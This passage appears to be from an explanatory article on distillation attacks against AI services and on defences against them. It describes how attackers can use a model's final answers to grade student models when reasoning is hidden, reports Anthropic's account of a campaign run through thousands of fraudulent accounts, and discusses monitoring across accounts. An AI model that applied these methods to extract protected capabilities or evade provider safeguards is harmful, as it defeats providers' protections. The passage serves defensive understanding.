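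These students had only half a billion parameters, and the tasks were mathematical, with answers that a program can check. Performance may be harder to recover this way on tasks without checkable answers. But both defences are designed to keep final answers correct. An attacker can therefore discard the reasoning and use the answers to mark the student's own attempts, even on problems without published solutions.

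### What the laboratories use

Commercial services mostly limit what they show. Javaheri and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google return a summary of the model's reasoning and hide the full trace. But in their tests, student models trained on reasoning reconstructed from summaries and final answers did about as well as those trained on full traces after reinforcement learning. Anthropic also blocks Claude Fable 5's answers about cybersecurity, and this reportedly foiled an attempt to distil the model's cybersecurity ability.

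Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three other laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In response, AI News' *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* advises companies to look for coordinated activity across accounts, verify customers more strictly and share intelligence. It also recommends safeguards that make outputs less useful for distillation without harming paying customers. Biased sampling could be one such safeguard.

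The accounts in Anthropic's announcement averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so monitoring each account separately would reveal little of the whole campaign. Javaheri and colleagues consider detection across many queries more promising than altering individual answers, but they think existing systems probably detect such campaigns only afterwards.
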